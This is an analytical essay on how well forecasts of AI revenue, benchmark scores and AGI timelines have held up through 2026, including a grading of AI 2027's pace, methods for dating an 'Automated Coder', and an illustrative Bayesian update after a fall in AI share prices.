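Aschenbrenner forecast revenue and AI researchers forecast AGI, so a difference in their accuracy could come from who made the forecasts rather than what they were forecasting. A survey by the AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, avoids this problem. Around the end of 2024, it asked the same 421 people to predict both test scores and revenue for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers with what happened.

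The forecasters were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems). They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) and too pessimistic about OSWorld (simple computer tasks) and Cybench (security competitions). They also underestimated revenue by almost half. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined run rate of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

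About half of that error came from the survey itself, so the error doesn't by itself show that revenue is harder to predict. The survey gave the starting figure as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI number from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the figure supplied, and actual growth was about 4.8-fold.

The errors on revenue and on the tests also look more alike when measured as the share of the actual change that forecasters predicted. They predicted 57% of the improvement on Cybench and 74% on OSWorld. On revenue, measured by ratios, they predicted 66% of the growth, or 79% after correcting the starting figure, so the revenue error was not unusually large compared with the test errors. Unlike revenue, test scores have a maximum, which limits how much a forecast can underestimate them.

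The same forecasters did poorly on questions about risk. Their median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for its models were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy. All three ratings rose, giving a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. The forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

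Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same kind of mistakes. She was too high on nearly every test and predicted revenue of $17 billion. Her forecasts for the end of 2026 have so far been too low for both revenue and capabilities. She expected $110 billion of revenue and an ECI score of 169. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $110 billion by October, without counting xAI, and *The Epoch Brief* reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. Her forecast of a 24-hour time horizon may never be scored, because METR's estimates for a single model in June ranged from 11 hours to more than 270.

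### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might progress until the end of 2027. The project compares the pace of real events with the pace in the story. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are taking twice as long.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that progress overall was at roughly 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Progress was furthest behind on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

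The overall figure depends heavily on the averaging method. The authors averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute. Averaging the predictions one by one gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Even a single prediction's score can depend on the baseline. The time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error. The published graph is the fairer test, because readers could see it in advance.

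By August 2026 the authors put progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the inaccurate ones about mid-2025 test scores, so not all of the rise reflects faster progress. The scenario has the leading company reaching $55 billion of revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic has exceeded that revenue by almost half, but its value on the day it listed was $1.75 trillion, 30% below the scenario's figure.

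### The results together

| Made | Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | | | | |
| 2020 | Cotra | Largest training run costs $1 billion by 2025 | About $500 million | 2 times too high |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | $500 billion of AI investment in 2026 | $600–750 billion | 17–33% too low |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | One company's AI revenue at $100 billion by mid-2026 | $65 billion | 1.5 times too high |
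| Late 2024 | AI Digest survey | Three developers' revenue at $16 billion, end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | 1.9 times too low |
| Dec 2024 | Cotra | The same, $17 billion | $30.5 billion | 1.8 times too low |
| April 2025 | Erdil | Growth slows 30% per doubling, implying $28 billion in August 2026 | $105 billion | 3.7 times too low |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Leading developer's revenue at $18 billion, end of 2025 | About $20 billion | 10% too low |
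| By Feb 2026 | OpenAI | 2.2-fold growth, to $46 billion, end of 2026 | $50 billion in November | At least 8% too low |
| By Feb 2026 | Anthropic | At most fourfold growth, to $36 billion, end of 2026 | $81 billion in October | At least 2.2 times too low so far |
| Feb 2026 | Epoch AI | Anthropic passes OpenAI in August 2026 | April, on reported figures | 4 months late |
| For 2026 | Cotra | Three developers' revenue at $110 billion, end of 2026 | $131 billion in October for two of them | At least 16% too low so far |
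| **Research** | | | | |
| 2022 | AI Impacts survey | Machines outperform people at every task by 2060 | Median moved to 2047 a year later | Not yet known |
| Late 2024 | AI Digest survey | RE-Bench 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| Late 2024 | AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Late 2024 | AI Digest survey | Cybench 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Late 2024 | AI Digest survey | OSWorld 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
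| Late 2024 | AI Digest survey | FrontierMath 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 10.5 points too high |
| For 2026 | Cotra | ECI 169, end of 2026 | 174 in November | At least 5 points too low |

### How much the record can show

Seven of the eight forecasts of revenue levels in the table were too low, but the forecasts are not independent. All eight concern the same few companies, and most of the misses have one cause, the success of coding agents from late 2025. If the eight were independent and each equally likely to be too high or too low, at least seven would be too low about 4% of the time. Counting them as three independent forecasts would be generous, and all three would be too low by chance 12.5% of the time.

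The scores also depend on whose forecasts are counted. People still discuss Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* partly because their numbers held up fairly well. The AI Digest recruited its forecasters mostly through X and its own newsletter, so they don't represent researchers in general. Half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, which makes their underestimate of revenue striking. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, helps correct for the tendency to remember successful forecasts. Of the 69 forecasts it made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed.

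A good forecasting record over one year is also weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. The two groups can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI describes this disagreement as a crucial difference between Erdil and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027* who expects AGI sooner.

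Showing that one kind of forecast is better would take far more data. If investment-based forecasts came closer 60% of the time, a scorer would need about 200 independent comparisons to have a good chance of distinguishing that from luck. The AI Digest survey supplied six questions on tests and revenue for 2025, and these weren't independent because their answers all depended on the same few models.

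## Combining the signals into one forecast

Some forecasters combine the two kinds of forecast because neither has a long enough record to justify ignoring the other. The most detailed published example is the August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project. It estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive using the time horizon, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and the leading developer's revenue.

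### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The project's model simulates the growth of effective compute. To get a date, the forecaster has to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and each method sets that number differently.

The original method starts with a guess about the time horizon an Automated Coder would have. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, at 80% reliability, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 impressed him. With his doubling time of four months, that change brings the date forward by about six months. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling will take less time than the last, and that assumption can move the date much further.

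The second method uses coding uplift. An uplift of 2 means that programmers work twice as fast with AI as without it. The project assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The gap is 19-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, which puts the Automated Coder 21 months away, in May 2028. The table shows the same calculation with other estimates the project considered.

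| Uplift today | Where the estimate comes from | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | April 2030 | March 2029 |
| 1.7 | Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate | August 2028 | January 2028 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The choice of starting uplift alone moves the forecast date by more than two and a half years. METR thought its result was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate the uplift. The 3.5-month doubling time also comes from surveys of these staff, corrected for an unusually strong model. The two surveys are hard to compare, because the first used the median answer of heavy users and the second used a geometric mean.

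One reader of the update objected that even an enormous speed-up does not show that a company could do without programmers, since a speed-up produces nothing if there are no programmers to use it. The full model handles this by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do keeps rising until it reaches all of them. If AI remained unable to do a few essential tasks, uplift could pass 20 without an Automated Coder.

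The third method fits the leading developer's revenue, R, to the Epoch Capabilities Index, E:

R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀) / 15)

Revenue therefore grows tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecaster guesses how much the leading company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder, and the formula converts that revenue into an ECI score. Because revenue is tied to ECI rather than to the date, the projection can slow down if data-centre construction slows, or speed up if AI takes over research.

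The guess about revenue is the weak point. One suggestion in a discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* was to watch for coding AI that would soon earn more than all software engineers combined. When a reader asked what OpenAI and Anthropic would be earning by the end of 2026, the project had no confident answer. The fit also leaves out profit margins and the share of compute that serves customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year, but the project expected growth to slow and assumed a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

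Each author chose their own weights for the three methods, and uplift gets the most weight because its threshold is the clearest. In April, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. The August update moved the group's dates slightly earlier. A third author, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

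### How much the agreement is worth

Kokotajlo wrote that the three methods had "independently" given him basically the same answer. They use different data, from METR's tests, surveys of programmers and company sales, but each method supplies only one number to a shared model, which applies the same projections of chips, researchers and software progress. If computing power grows more slowly than projected, all three dates move later. Halstead pointed out that nobody had updated those projections since December.

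Each author's guesses are also connected, because the same person made them all. The authors tried not to look at results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's answer before he made his guesses. Kokotajlo also picked a longer doubling time partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and Greenblatt. Greenblatt's forecast in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a little under a 30% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, is therefore not an independent check on Kokotajlo's date.

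Averaging forecasts helps less when their errors are correlated. If each method is typically wrong by 18 months and the errors are independent, averaging three methods would cut the typical error to about 10 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, which is only a guess, averaging would cut it only to about 16 months.

The project's way of combining the methods avoids this mistake because it mixes the three probability distributions by weight, so three identical forecasts produce a combined forecast exactly as wide as each one. Kokotajlo added his extra confidence afterwards, as a personal adjustment. He also moved his date one month earlier because the scenario *AI 2027*, at 75% of its original pace, would reach the Automated Coder in mid-2027. He helped write that scenario, so it isn't an independent check either.

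Forecasts differ more between people than between methods. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model, but their forecasts were two years apart. In a comment published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland guessed that, apart from explicit parameters, the biggest cause was "a pure vibes-level difference" about how soon today's coding agents lead to an Automated Coder. Agreement between methods would be much better evidence if a different person had set the parameters for each one without seeing the others' results.

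### Testing the revenue fit

The revenue formula had its first test on new data in autumn 2026. The table applies it to Anthropic. The first three rows use ECI scores from Epoch AI, and the last row uses the score of 174 that Claude Fable 5.2 got in November. Each prediction starts from the revenue and score in the row above.

| Date of revenue figure | Anthropic model | ECI | Predicted run rate | Actual run rate |
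|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.3 | – | $1 billion |
| Start of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | $11 billion | $9 billion |
| End of July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | $61 billion | $65 billion |
| End of October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | $381 billion | $81 billion |

The first two predictions are very accurate, but the project chose its formula after seeing those results. The third is almost five times too high.

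Timing explains part of the failure. Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, so nobody had paid for it by the end of October. *The Epoch Brief* puts the previous record score at 169, which predicts revenue of $176 billion, still more than twice the actual figure. Epoch AI also revises its scores. Its *Claude Opus 4.5* lists that model at 152, two points above the score in the table. A two-point difference changes predicted revenue by 36%, but neither this nor the timing correction closes the gap.

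A projection by date was much more accurate, though still 20% to 30% too high. It had Anthropic's revenue growing five- to sevenfold a year from July's $65 billion, to between $97 billion and $106 billion by the end of October. ECI rose 11.5 points in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, nearly twice the pace the project had assumed, while revenue growth slowed.

This disagreement changes the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading company will earn $1 trillion a year when it has an Automated Coder. Starting from July's figures, the formula gives an ECI of about 180 at that revenue, which models would reach about five months after November if they gained 15 points a year. Starting from $81 billion and an ECI of 174, the formula gives about 190, which models would reach 13 months after November at the same rate.

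Revenue may still catch up. By May 2027, customers will have had Fable 5.2 for six months. If no developer's revenue run rate has passed $200 billion by then, the pattern of tenfold revenue growth per 15 points will appear to have held only while the first customers were adopting coding agents.

### The order in which signals move

Forecasters who combine signals have to allow for the lags between them. Capital spending moves first, and it can precede the capability it pays for by two years or more because construction, training and testing take time.

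Commitments come earlier still. At the start of November, Nolan reported that Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. A later filing raised its purchase and lease commitments to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic expects to incur only half of that by the end of 2030. These contracts are evidence of what it hopes to need in the 2030s, but they are little help in predicting how good its models will be next year.

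New capabilities usually appear inside a company before the public sees them. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before its release. Benchmark scores follow once outsiders can test the model, and revenue comes last.

Opus 4.5 shows the final lag, between a model's release and its effect on revenue. Anthropic released it on November 24, 2025, with an ECI score of 150, three points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier. By early February, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year. Some of that came from customers who had signed up before Opus 4.5, but Anthropic's total run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, according to You and Bye. Its quarterly revenue rose from $4.8 billion to $11.6 billion by the second quarter. Revenue thus responded within two to five months of the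 release, and it reflected a commercial importance that the model's ECI score had not indicated.

Because of these lags, when a boom ends, some signals will fall while others keep rising. If companies cut their orders in 2027, data centres already under construction would keep opening and models would probably keep improving into 2028 or 2029. Rising test scores in those years wouldn't be evidence that the cuts were harmless.

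Monthly revenue changes faster than the other signals, but it is too noisy to mark a turning point. Blodget (2026) estimated in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* that Anthropic had barely grown between July and September. The article was published in mid-October, a month in which Anthropic grew very fast.

### What commercial data miss

Sales figures leave out the models that developers keep for themselves. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use. A forecaster would learn more about these models from staff surveys about uplift, if the companies publish the results.

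Companies can also slow down by choice. Anthropic supported a July petition that called for ways to pace frontier development, according to a statement quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters could not have seen that decision in Anthropic's revenue or chip contracts. The effect may be small, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. But the project based its August dates on the assumption that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so using them as predictions requires an allowance for deliberate delays.

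Regulation can delay the sale of an AI capability that already exists. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of three major bills that Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three bills is law. If the MONITOR Act passed, a developer might have to wait months to sell a finished model, and revenue would understate progress. Limits on training would delay the capability itself. Share prices reflect investors' guesses about such laws, mixed with everything else that affects profits.

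Governments can pay for AI without expecting any revenue, so a forecaster who relied on sales and share prices could easily miss a government project. Such a project could also continue through a market crash that stopped private developers. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government brings the country's AI developers together in mid-2026 and puts great effort into acquiring chips. The AI Futures Project thinks it would probably have heard by now if this had happened.

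### Updating on a fall in share prices

This autumn AI shares fell sharply while developers' combined revenue kept growing. A fall in share prices may be evidence that the technology is less promising than it seemed, and it may also cut off the money for building more. Estimating these two effects on the forecast separately avoids counting the same bad news twice.

All the probabilities in this example are illustrative. Call AI "fast" if current methods would produce AGI by the end of 2030 given steady funding, and "slow" otherwise. A forecaster starts with a 30% chance of fast, which is odds of 0.43 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by how much more likely the evidence is if AI is fast:

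new odds = old odds × P(evidence if fast) ÷ P(evidence if slow)

Crashes have followed about half of all sharp rises in an industry's shares, so a fall was quite likely whether AI is fast or slow. Suppose it had a 40% chance if AI is fast and 50% if it is slow. The fall then lowers the odds of fast AI to 0.34, or a probability of 26%. Suppose also that, after such a fall, revenue has a 70% chance of continuing to grow quickly if AI is fast and 50% if it is slow. Seeing that growth raises the odds to 0.48, or 32%.

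The forecaster then considers funding. Suppose the fall raises the chance of a deep, lasting cut in AI spending from 10% to 25%, and that fast AI still produces AGI by the end of 2030 in 60% of cases after such a cut. The table also includes a case in which revenue stalls and the chance of a cut rises to 50%.

| Illustrative probability | Before the fall | Shares fall, revenue grows | Shares fall, revenue stalls |
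|---|---|---|---|
| AI is fast | 30% | 32% | 17% |
| Deep cut in spending | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| AGI by the end of 2030 | 29% | 29% | 14% |

On these numbers, a fall in share prices should halve the forecast if revenue has stalled, but shouldn't change it if revenue is still growing. Someone who trusts investors more might think the fall was twice as likely if AI is slow, which would lower the forecast from 29% to 21% even with revenue growing. The reason for the fall also matters. The part caused by votes to restrict data centres belongs in the second row of the table, because those votes made building harder but were hardly evidence about whether current methods work.

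Revenue growth can raise the forecast only if it is new information. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was public before the heaviest selling in November, so a forecaster whose 30% already reflected it can't count it again. Leaving out the revenue step would lower the forecast to 23%. October's figures came out after that selling, so they can count as new evidence, but OpenAI's run rate was roughly flat in October and November, which weakens the case for raising the odds as much as the example does.
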